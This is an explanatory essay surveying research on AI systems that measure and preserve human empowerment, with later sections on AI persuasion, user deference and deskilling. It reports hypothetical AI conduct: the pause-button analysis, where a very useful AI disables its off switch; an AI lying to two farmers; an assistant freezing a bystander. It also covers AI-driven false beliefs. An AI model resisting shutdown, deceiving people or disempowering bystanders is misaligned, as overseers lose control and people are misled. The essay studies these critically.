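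They tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program that had learned to copy recorded play stood in for the human cook. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Empowerment via successor representations | Guessing the reward | AvE | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
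| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but in the cramped room both rival methods did worse than an assistant that moved at random, so beating them there means little. Its advantage over random moves was about 20 to 40 per cent. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the human cook put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a second pot was nearly full. This followed the cook's lead but was somewhat slower. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people. They also warn that reversing one sign in it would train a system to reduce somebody's empowerment, such as a political opponent's.

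Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Programmers often use an assistant that suggests the next piece of code, but it may write a long block that starts well and then makes a decision the programmer would have made differently. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

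The researchers reasoned that typing easily predicted code gives a programmer little influence over the result. They took existing programs, cut each off at a random point, and used a language model to estimate how predictable the rest was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, and to stop there. This method doesn't require user ratings or guesses about what users are trying to build.

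Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 programming problems, with another language model playing the programmer. With the best-known of the small models they trained, the simulated programmer succeeded more than twice as often as with the strongest alternative. They then asked 18 people to work on a problem for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, the new one and an untrained model that made only short suggestions. Fourteen preferred the new assistant. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and people deleted less of what they had accepted. This second test doesn't establish that the new assistant helped people solve more problems.

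Participants still rejected about 92 per cent of the new assistant's suggestions, compared with 94 per cent of the other's, so what it treated as obvious was usually not what they wanted. One reason may be that a continuation had to be about 80 per cent likely in the simulated test, but only about 6 per cent likely in the version people used. Ellis and colleagues chose that version because people in a small trial had liked it.

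Predictability is also only a rough guide to influence. A programmer's choice of variable name may be hard to predict but make no difference, and someone may lose their house because of a standard contract clause that was easy to predict. A better model of consequences could correct this fault in the estimate.

But a superintelligence could worsen a different problem, which is that effective empowerment itself treats a choice others can foresee as one that hardly matters. Ellis and colleagues expect future assistants to take an action for a person whenever the person would predictably take it anyway. In their experiment, the model that judged predictability saw only the code so far and not the problem the programmer was solving, which made much of the programmer's work hard to predict. A system that knew a man extremely well might be 99 per cent sure that he would propose to his girlfriend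 in the spring, and by this rule it could send the proposal for him. Channel capacity avoids this problem, since he could still choose not to propose.

### Commitments, long menus, harmful options and ignorance

A more capable assistant would estimate empowerment better, but if the measure is wrong, that would only make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised the parents' empowerment might try to stop them from having the child. In Salge and Polani's example, an agent that maximises its own empowerment may go to the edge of a cliff, where it could jump off, but it won't jump if it could do much less at the bottom. For the same reason, the assistant may protect the parents' ability to have a child but try to prevent them from using it.

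Sometimes the assistant's only mistake is in estimating a person's future options. Medical school takes up most of a student's evenings for years but leads to many careers, which an assistant that looked only a year ahead would miss. But people who marry or take religious vows often mean to give up the alternatives for good. Even an assistant with perfect foresight would predict fewer options for them, so the mistake is in using the number of options as the measure. Hovering in Lunar Lander may have the same cause, since a craft that has landed can no longer land anywhere else.

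*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the title of a companion paper by Klyubin and colleagues, suggests a more modest rule. An assistant could keep people's options open until they choose, then help with whatever they chose. This would solve the problem for vows, but the assistant would have to tell a considered decision from a passing mood, which would again require guessing about people's aims.

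Both versions of the measure work poorly when a person has too many options to compare. Suppose a man has to choose one of 1,024 pension plans and has time to compare about eight. His channel capacity is 10 bits, because each choice leads to a different pension. If somebody cut the list to the best eight, his capacity would fall to 3 bits, although he would probably choose better. Effective empowerment doesn't solve this, because he scores the full 10 bits if he gives up and picks at random, since his choices still determine the result, but zero if he sensibly takes the recommended plan every time.

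Improving the estimate would not change these scores. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) objects that channel capacity ignores people's limited ability to choose well and whether they can reach their goals, and proposes a measure based on goals instead.

When an assistant adds a harmful option, it is harder to tell whether the fault lies in the measure or the estimate. Suppose a man who has stopped drinking has seven ways to spend the evening, and an assistant adds an eighth by giving him the key to the drinks cabinet. His capacity rises from 2.8 to 3 bits, because capacity assumes that he can freely choose to leave the cabinet shut. But if the assistant planned for his empowerment over several years and predicted his behaviour realistically, it would see that he might start drinking again and lose his job. An assistant that overlooked this risk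 would have estimated his empowerment poorly. Salge and Polani's agent similarly stays back from a cliff if it might slip, but they accept that their method would have to look much further ahead to handle cases like the drinker's.

The better estimate would give the assistant a reason to hide the key even if the man asked for it. Hiding it might be right, but it is paternalistic, and the assistant could justify a great deal of paternalism as a way to protect his future options. The measure also doesn't protect people from harms that leave them able to act. If a medicine caused the man constant pain but didn't stop him from doing anything, his empowerment would be the same with or without it. This is a fault in the measure itself, which leaves out how his life feels to him.

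People can also have a lot of influence without knowing what their actions will do. If a new hospital manager had eight unlabelled buttons, each of which closed a different ward, her channel capacity would be 3 bits, the same as if the buttons were labelled, because channel capacity depends only on whether different actions have different results. She would have power over the hospital, but she couldn't use it to carry out any plan.

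Klyubin and colleagues deal with part of this problem by counting only effects that the person can perceive. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, it doesn't add to your empowerment. A superintelligent assistant that counted everything it could detect would overestimate people's influence. But the manager does perceive her results, since she soon finds out which ward has closed. She doesn't know the result before she acts, and channel capacity doesn't account for that. She could learn what the buttons do by pressing each one in turn, but that would close eight wards.

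Effective empowerment could even give the assistant a reason to keep her ignorant. If she presses buttons at random, she scores 3 bits. Suppose the assistant labels the buttons, and she closes the one ward she sees is empty. If the assistant already knew she would choose that ward, her score falls to zero.

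## Empowering many people at once

The empowering assistants described so far each served one person in a world with nobody else to consider. Real assistants will work among people they don't serve. A manager's assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms for her, making it harder for her co-workers to organise their own work. This can happen even if the assistant isn't designed to harm them and has no information about them. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give this example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, and call the co-workers' loss of influence bystander disempowerment.

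### When helping one person costs another

Yang and colleagues measure the loss by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same place, among the same people. The bystander's disempowerment is their total empowerment with the reference assistant minus their total with the trained one. Empowerment here means effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence that person's location three steps later. In the experiments, the reference assistant chooses its actions at random.

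This definition covers losses that a check on outcomes would miss. A colleague may still get a meeting room every week because the assistant happens to leave one free, but if she would get the same room at the same hour whatever she requested, her requests no longer have any influence.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which a bystander must end up worse off. They define a trade-off as an action that raises the user's empowerment over time and lowers the bystander's. Suppose a trained assistant makes ten more trade-offs than the reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, for a total loss of at least 2 bits. If everything else the assistant does differently restores at most 1 bit, the bystander ends up worse off. The result is little more than simple arithmetic, but it shows that the harm depends on how often an assistant chooses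 trade-offs as well as on whether its surroundings allow them.

To see how often assistants do choose them, the researchers simulated small grids, five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal square and got a new goal on reaching it. Boxes hemmed in the user at the start, so the assistant had something useful to do. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with that. Neither aim took any account of the bystander, who lost influence in these shares of the layouts:

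| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

When the assistant could move only the boxes next to it, its aim made no significant difference. With the two more capable assistants, maximising empowerment did much less harm. Greater ability didn't always increase the harm. Among the empowerment-maximising assistants, the rate fell from 56 to 31 per cent when the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

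The goal-inferring assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant calculated the user's options by assuming that the bystander moved at random, so it had already accounted for those movements. Its better record may therefore be due more to this modelling shortcut than to anything in its aim that protects bystanders.

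Other assistants did harm in less obvious ways. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the paper's definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant whose side effects were as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would score about 50 per cent, and only the 96 per cent figure is far above that. The rows are also hard to compare, because each trained assistant is measured against a random one with the same abilities. In the last row, the random assistant can freeze people and sometimes does, which makes the trained assistant look better.

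The grid simulations show that an assistant can disempower a bystander without any malice. But the simulated bystanders never adapted to what the assistant did, so we can't infer from them how often this would happen in an office, where colleagues complain, change their habits or go to the manager's boss.

One possible remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 further layouts. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced how often users reached their goals.

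A simple sum also ignores how empowerment is distributed. Two people with 2 bits each score the same as one person with 4 bits and another with none, so the sum would not penalize the assistant for taking all of one person's empowerment and giving it to the other.

### A score for everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham designed a score that favours the more equal arrangement. They list conditions that a fair measure of human power should meet and prove which formulas meet them. The score has several layers, starting with how well one person could reach one goal.

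A goal here is any condition of the world that someone might want, such as being in the kitchen. The AI uses a model of how a person would behave if she had a given goal to estimate her chance of reaching it, without guessing which goals people actually have. That chance, discounted for delay, is her capability, C, for the goal. If the woman in the wheelchair would reach the kitchen in two steps with probability 0.9, and each step of delay reduces C by 1 per cent, then C = 0.9 × 0.99² ≈ 0.88. C ranges from 0 for a goal she can't reach to 1 for a goal she has already reached.

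The next layer combines her capabilities into her individual power, I:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum covers all her possible goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which rewards reliability. Suppose she can reach either of two rooms with certainty. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so she has 1 bit of power. If she could instead choose any of four rooms but would reach it only half the time, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, which is 0 bits. With ζ = 1, the two situations would score the same, although most people would prefer the more reliable wheelchair.

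Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a few conditions. The score must not depend on the order in which goals are listed, and adding goals that a person can't reach must not change it. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must raise the score. If two parts of a person's life are independent, her power in both together must equal the sum of her power in each.

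Unlike channel capacity, the formula gives the hospital manager more power when her eight ward-closing buttons have labels. Without labels, she has a one-in-eight chance of closing the ward she means to close. Ignoring delay and counting only the eight closures as goals, the sum is 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8, so her power is −3 bits. With labels it is 3 bits, so the AI has a good reason to label the buttons.

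Channel capacity can be a misleading measure of people's power even when they know what their actions do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. She could have either seven switches that she can flip freely but that affect none of her goals, or controls that let her reach whichever goal she likes. The switches give her 9 bits of capacity and the useful controls about 3.7, so an AI that maximised capacity would give her the switches. Under the paper's assumptions, the opposite mistake is impossible because anyone who can reliably reach many separate goals must have a certain minimum capacity.

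Counting goals has its own weakness, since the score depends on who writes the list. Suppose a list contains fifty kinds of coffee and the freedom to leave the country, all fully attainable. Closing the border would lower the score by log₂ 51 − log₂ 50, or about 0.03 bits, exactly as much as running out of one kind of coffee would. To address this, Heitzig and Potham suggest counting every state of the world as a goal, but somebody would still have to decide how finely to divide the world into states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI maximising this kind of score could manipulate the choice of goals, a problem they take up in a separate manuscript.

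### Protecting a person's last choice

To combine everyone's individual power into one figure for the present, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum covers all the people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the score opposes inequality. With ξ = 1, each person contributes one divided by the number of goals they can effectively reach. Someone with two goals contributes 1/2, someone with four contributes 1/4, and the AI tries to keep the total small.

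If two people have 2 bits each, each can reach four goals, so the total is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and P = 1. If one has 0 bits and the other has 4, the total is 1 + 1/16 and P is about −0.09. Adding the bits would give 4 in both cases.

Several conditions lead to this formula. Everyone must count equally. A transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the score, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions. This is a standard principle in the economics of inequality. Adding an imaginary person with unlimited power must leave the score unchanged, which keeps the AI focused on people with little power. An alternative to the transfer principle requires that some losses to one person be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. Heitzig and Potham admit that these demands may look extreme, and defend them by appealing to the idea that everyone has certain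 minimal rights.

The formula therefore protects a person's last bit, meaning their last choice between two goals. Suppose one person and k others have 1 bit each. Everyone contributes 2^(−ξ), so the total is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). If the first person loses their last bit, their contribution rises to 1. The others' contributions shrink towards zero as they gain power but never reach it, so the new total is always above 1. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, the old total was 1 or less, so nothing the others gain can make up for the loss. This protects the person against one other when ξ = 1, three when ξ = 2, and 1,023 when ξ = 10.

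An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), used ξ = 1, which gives weak protection in a group of any size. If two others each rise from 1 bit to 2, their gains exactly offset the first person's loss, because the total is 3/2 both before and after.

In a large society, even smaller gains per person can outweigh one person's loss. Suppose a million people can each reach 1,024 goals, and one woman can reach only two. Reducing her to one goal, which leaves her no choice, adds 1/2 to the total. Giving each of the million people one more goal reduces it by about 0.95. An AI with ξ = 1 would accept this trade because the total falls overall.

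A higher ξ makes the trade harder to justify. With ξ = 2, each of the million would need about 2,200 goals before their gains outweighed her loss. To protect her absolutely in a world of 8 billion people with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 33, and the AI would give almost no weight to anyone except whoever had least. Choosing ξ is a moral decision about how large a loss to one person is justified by small gains for many, and the conditions only require ξ to be positive.

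The formula would also give an AI that can influence population size a reason to discourage births, because one person with 2 bits gives P = 2, while two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics and with who counts as human, much like those in other theories of welfare.

### Power over time

The last layer, L, combines present and future values of P:

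L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

The sum covers every time step from now on, and γ (gamma) makes later steps count for less. E is the average over possible futures, η (eta) sets the penalty for uneven power over time, and ρ (rho) sets the penalty for uncertainty. With η and ρ both set to 1 and no discounting, two years with P = 2 score 1 bit, while a year at 1 followed by a year at 3 scores only 0.68. An even chance of a future worth 0 bits or 4 bits scores 0.91, less than half the score of a guaranteed 2 bits. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid gambling with people's power or sacrificing one generation's power for the next.

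An AI that uses this score chooses its actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, and another number sets how strongly it favours them. If that number is 5, an action that scores 1 bit more than the only alternative is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely, so the AI takes it 97 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They think their measures almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power, and that an AI that pushed the score as high as possible might badly damage those aspects.

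Soft maximisation protects least where the measure is most wrong. If a disastrous plan scored 10 bits higher than a harmless one, the AI would be 2⁵⁰ times as likely to choose it, so it would almost never choose the harmless plan. A superintelligence would be unusually good at finding plans with very high scores, including those that score well only because of a flaw in the measure.

### Menus, confirmations and shares

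Heitzig and Potham then work out what such an AI would do in very simple situations. In one of them, it decides how many options to offer a person when each option leads to a different goal. The person picks the option they want with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where k is the number of options and β (beta) measures how rational the person is. With β = 3 and two options, they get what they want 95 per cent of the time. Multiplying the number of options by the square of this probability, since ζ = 2, gives the number of goals they can effectively reach:

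| Options offered | Chance of getting the one they want | Effective number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 74% | 4.4 |
| 19 | 53% | 5.3 |
| 100 | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 |

The best number of options is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 19 here. The AI would therefore shorten the list for the man with 1,024 pension plans, although with 19 to choose from he would still end up with the wrong plan nearly half the time.

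More rational people would hardly do better, because with ζ = 2 the AI gives them a longer menu, until they again choose wrongly about half the time. Setting ζ to 5 would cut the menu to about five options and raise the man's chance of getting what he wants to 83 per cent. Mathematically, ζ can be any value above 1, so designers would have to decide how many mistakes to accept in exchange for a longer menu.

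The AI would also ask people to confirm their orders. Suppose someone wants it to do either A or B, but asks for the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. If the AI acts on the first order, it makes the wrong choice equally often. If it asks for confirmation, it does the wrong thing only when the person makes the same mistake twice in a row, and if the two answers differ, they start again. Each step of delay reduces the person's capability by 1 per cent. That capability is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two, so the AI does best to act once the person has said the same thing twice. If each step reduced capability by only 0.1 per cent, it would do better to ask for a second confirmation.

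In the off-switch game, an assistant loses its reason to wait for people as it becomes more certain of what they want. Here the AI never forms a view about what the person wants, so learning more about them wouldn't remove its reason to ask. The number of questions it asks depends on the person's mistakes and patience.

The AI has another reason to delay irreversible actions, because they end the person's power to choose something else. Heitzig and Potham say it would eventually obey, since an option the AI never carries out adds nothing to anyone's power. But their calculation assumes an AI that cares only about the present. One that cared about future power might delay much longer, so the couple who want a child might still face many questions.

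An AI that could bind itself would usually promise in advance how it would respond to each command, because people plan better when they know what their orders will do. If it could offer only a few buttons, it could group people's possible goals and label one button for each group. Heitzig and Potham's proof about commitment assumes one perfectly rational person and an AI that cannot break its promises. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence's promises unbreakable. The AI in the proof also commits itself to the policy it already considers best, which may not be the one people would have asked for.

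When two people need the same resource, the AI would usually divide it equally, giving it all to one of them only if a share were nearly useless. For example, two people who each got half a wheelchair would have 0 bits of power. If a whole wheelchair is worth 2 bits, giving it to one of them lowers the total from 2 to 1.25. The score doesn't determine which of them should have it. Heitzig and Potham also expect the AI to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, and to be especially reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others, but they don't prove this.

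### Pause buttons, useful lies and unequal gains

Heitzig and Potham also predict some less welcome behaviour. The AI would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would end its help for good. In their numerical example, the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100. It leaves the pause button working if it expects people to keep it paused less than about 9 per cent of the time.

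That figure appears to rest on a slip. The proof scores a person who has y bits with a power of y, while the definition of L requires a power of 2. With the definition as written and ξ = η = 1, the AI leaves the pause button on, rather than disabling both buttons, only if

p × γ × (2^d − 1) < 1

where p is the share of time that people would keep it paused and d is the number of bits its help is worth. The button itself gives people 1 bit, the choice of whether the AI is running, but they lose d bits whenever they use it. For help worth 2 bits and γ = 0.99, the AI would tolerate being off about a third of the time. For help worth 10 bits, it would tolerate less than 0.1 per cent. The more useful the AI, the less interruption it would put up with, and a superintelligence would presumably be extremely useful. Heitzig and Potham did warn in 2025 that an AI that considered itself very empowering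 might disable its pause button.

Their general reply is that such behaviour occurs only when it increases human power, so it may not be undesirable. But the AI acts on its own estimate of whether human power will increase, and people want a pause button mainly for when that estimate is wrong. An AI that greatly overestimated how much it was helping would be the most likely to disable the button.

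The AI might also mislead people about one another. Suppose two farmers share a reservoir that will run dry if both take all the water they want. Each would hold back if he believed the other was holding back. The AI could tell each farmer that the other was holding back before this was true, and the reservoir would last. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging this with a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the AI predicts. The penalty would work against lies that stay false, but it wouldn't stop this one, because both farmers would hold back once they believed it, which would make it true.

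An AI could also gain more power than it gives people. If it does scientific research and shares the results, people may understand only a few of them. They might gain 1 bit while the AI gains 20, and the score would count only theirs. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this matters as long as people gain too. It matters if people have to control the AI, since its abilities would be growing faster than their capacity to restrain it. It also matters on Pettit's view, because the AI could become able to interfere with everyone at will while their measured power kept rising.

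Like the calculation for the robot in the laser beam, the score also doesn't account for dependence, because options that rely on the AI's cooperation count the same as any others. Heitzig and Potham propose that the AI plan as if, at every step, there were a small chance that it would break down or start working against people. It would then have a reason to teach people to do without it. This answers part of Pettit's complaint well, because it penalizes dependence even if the AI never misbehaves. The size of the penalty depends on the probability the designers choose.

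All these predictions come from toy models or informal argument, and most of the models contain only one person. The only published experiment with the approach seems to be in the 2025 paper, where Heitzig and Potham put one simulated person behind a locked door in a small grid and counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The result is encouraging about helpfulness, but an experiment with one person can't test how the AI would share power among several. The 2026 paper promises a companion paper with empirical tests, which does not seem to have appeared yet. It also calls for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

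Heitzig and Potham also sketch a more modest use for the score, as a limit on assistants that otherwise serve their own principals. The assistant could take only actions that it didn't expect to reduce everyone's combined power in the long run. Suppose a user and a bystander can each reach eight goals. With ξ = 1, their total is 1/4, and a higher total means less combined power. An action that left the user with 16 goals and the bystander with 4 would raise the total to 5/16, so the assistant couldn't take it. An action that left them with 16 and 7 would lower the total to about 0.21, so the assistant could take it without asking the bystander, who would lose one goal.

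## Whether choices stay one's own when AI advises

Scores like Heitzig and Potham's measure what people are able to bring about. A woman could score well on all of them and still let an AI adviser run her life, because she keeps all her options even if she always takes the one it recommends. Whether her choices are still her own depends on how she gets from the advice to a decision.

### Formal and real authority

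In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished two kinds of authority in a company. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A director who signs whatever her better-informed deputy gives her has only formal authority. A person with an AI adviser has formal authority if nothing happens until she approves it. She has real authority if she has a fair chance of noticing and rejecting bad advice.

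How often someone agrees with an AI adviser doesn't show whether she has real authority over her decisions. Suppose a planning officer rules on 200 building applications a year and follows the AI's recommendation in 198 of them. She may be checking each one and finding that it is usually right, or she may be signing without reading. Her employer could find out by adding ten deliberately bad recommendations. Rejecting eight of them would mean she has real authority over most of her decisions, while approving all ten would mean the system is making them.

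A person who has the final say over a decision could still lose real authority to an AI adviser in three ways. The AI might persuade her with arguments she can't assess. She might get used to deferring and stop asking herself whether the advice is right. Or she might try to judge the advice and find that she has lost the skill, or never acquired it.

### Persuasion

Someone who changes her mind because an adviser gave her a good reason has used her judgement, but the worry is that a bad reason would have persuaded her just as easily.

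*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a non-political chat.

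The humans had a good chance to do well. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers were professionals who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
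|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

After allowing for chance, Hackenburg and colleagues found nobody among 275 human persuaders who did better than the AI. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

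The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's views moved.

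The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. People were free to disagree but had little ability to reject false claims, so their authority over what they came to believe was largely formal.

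When 2,782 participants rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. One conversation therefore changes little in the long run. An adviser that people consult every day might renew its influence before it fades, but these experiments didn't test that.

The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, and the listeners were paid volunteers talking to a stranger. The results are good evidence of what an adviser could do if its operators wanted to change minds, but much weaker evidence of what happens when someone just asks for advice.

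### The habit of deferring

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs about reality, value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms.

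Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds of harm made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

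In some of the worst cases, users clearly lost authority over their own decisions. Some asked Claude 50 or 100 times in one conversation what to say to a romantic interest. Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait, and they seem to have sent the messages mostly or entirely unchanged. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Most of these users were actively looking for instructions, and Claude didn't force this on anyone.

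The researchers found signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations that someone had already acted against their own values. Typically, the person had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.048 per cent of conversations, someone had adopted a false belief, and most of those people expressed no regret.

Users' ratings followed the same pattern. They rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. They gave poor ratings to conversations that led them to act in ways they regretted, but good ratings to those that left them with false beliefs. A developer who relied on ratings would learn about the harms users notice, but might train the model to cause more of the harms they don't notice.

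These figures come from users of one company, Anthropic, which employed two of the four authors. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, a serious limitation when studying a habit. If someone asks Claude forty sensible questions a day and always does what it suggests, each conversation may look harmless. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the potential for harm increased between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether this was because of changes in the model, its users or which users left ratings.

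They don't count deference as a harm, since patients defer to doctors and children to parents, often rightly. Their definition also concerns what happens to people, not what they are able to do. A woman whose AI adviser always acted on her values would not count as disempowered, even if she could no longer judge its advice. Real authority is a stricter standard, and it couldn't be assessed from these transcripts.

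### What people can do once the AI is gone

Researchers can test whether AI weakens people's skills by taking it away and seeing how they manage. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant, then took a quiz. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, reports an average score of 50 per cent for those who had used AI and 67 per cent for those who hadn't. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, a skill people also need to check an AI's work. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster.

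Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Among the 52 mostly junior engineers in the trial, those who asked the AI to explain concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent (InfoQ, 2026). But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The trial also measured how much people learned in one session, so it doesn't show that AI erodes skills they already have.

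*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who had asked did worse in the last round. Here too, the people who asked may have differed from those who didn't.

A 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that using AI may weaken doctors' established skills. It covered endoscopists in Poland who had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel on the screen. When they worked without AI, the rate at which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before the AI arrived to 22.4 per cent afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. If AI caused the fall, patients examined without it were worse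 off because their doctors had used it on others. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns that other factors might have influenced the result.

A Norwegian trial didn't find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

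| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The researchers concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill. With so few doctors, though, the trial could have missed a moderate change. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reasonably concludes that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting such losses are.

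There is less evidence that using AI makes people more capable without it. The best example may be board games. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to programs that beat the best players has improved human play, and the researchers hoped for the same effect in debaters. After the first experiment, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could also return to any moment in their old conversations and see what the AI would have said. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but they gained only 1 point in persuasiveness, which could easily have been chance.

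*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a pattern of practice typical of people who work with AI. For most users, a stronger pattern went with slower improvement. But among those who started in the AI era and reached a leading university contest, the users whose practice shifted most towards the pattern tended to do better without AI. The study suggests that qualifying for the contest filters out people who let AI do their practice for them, and leaves those who use it to practise better. Because the study is observational, it can't rule out that talented people just get more out of any tool.

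AI doesn't always weaken people's skills, but it easily can when it does the part of the work they learn from. Nobody knows how common this is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage records cover millions of people but don't show what anyone has learned, while controlled experiments measure learning in only a few people. A country could lose a skill this way without the loss showing up in any statistics.

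### What developers tell their models to do

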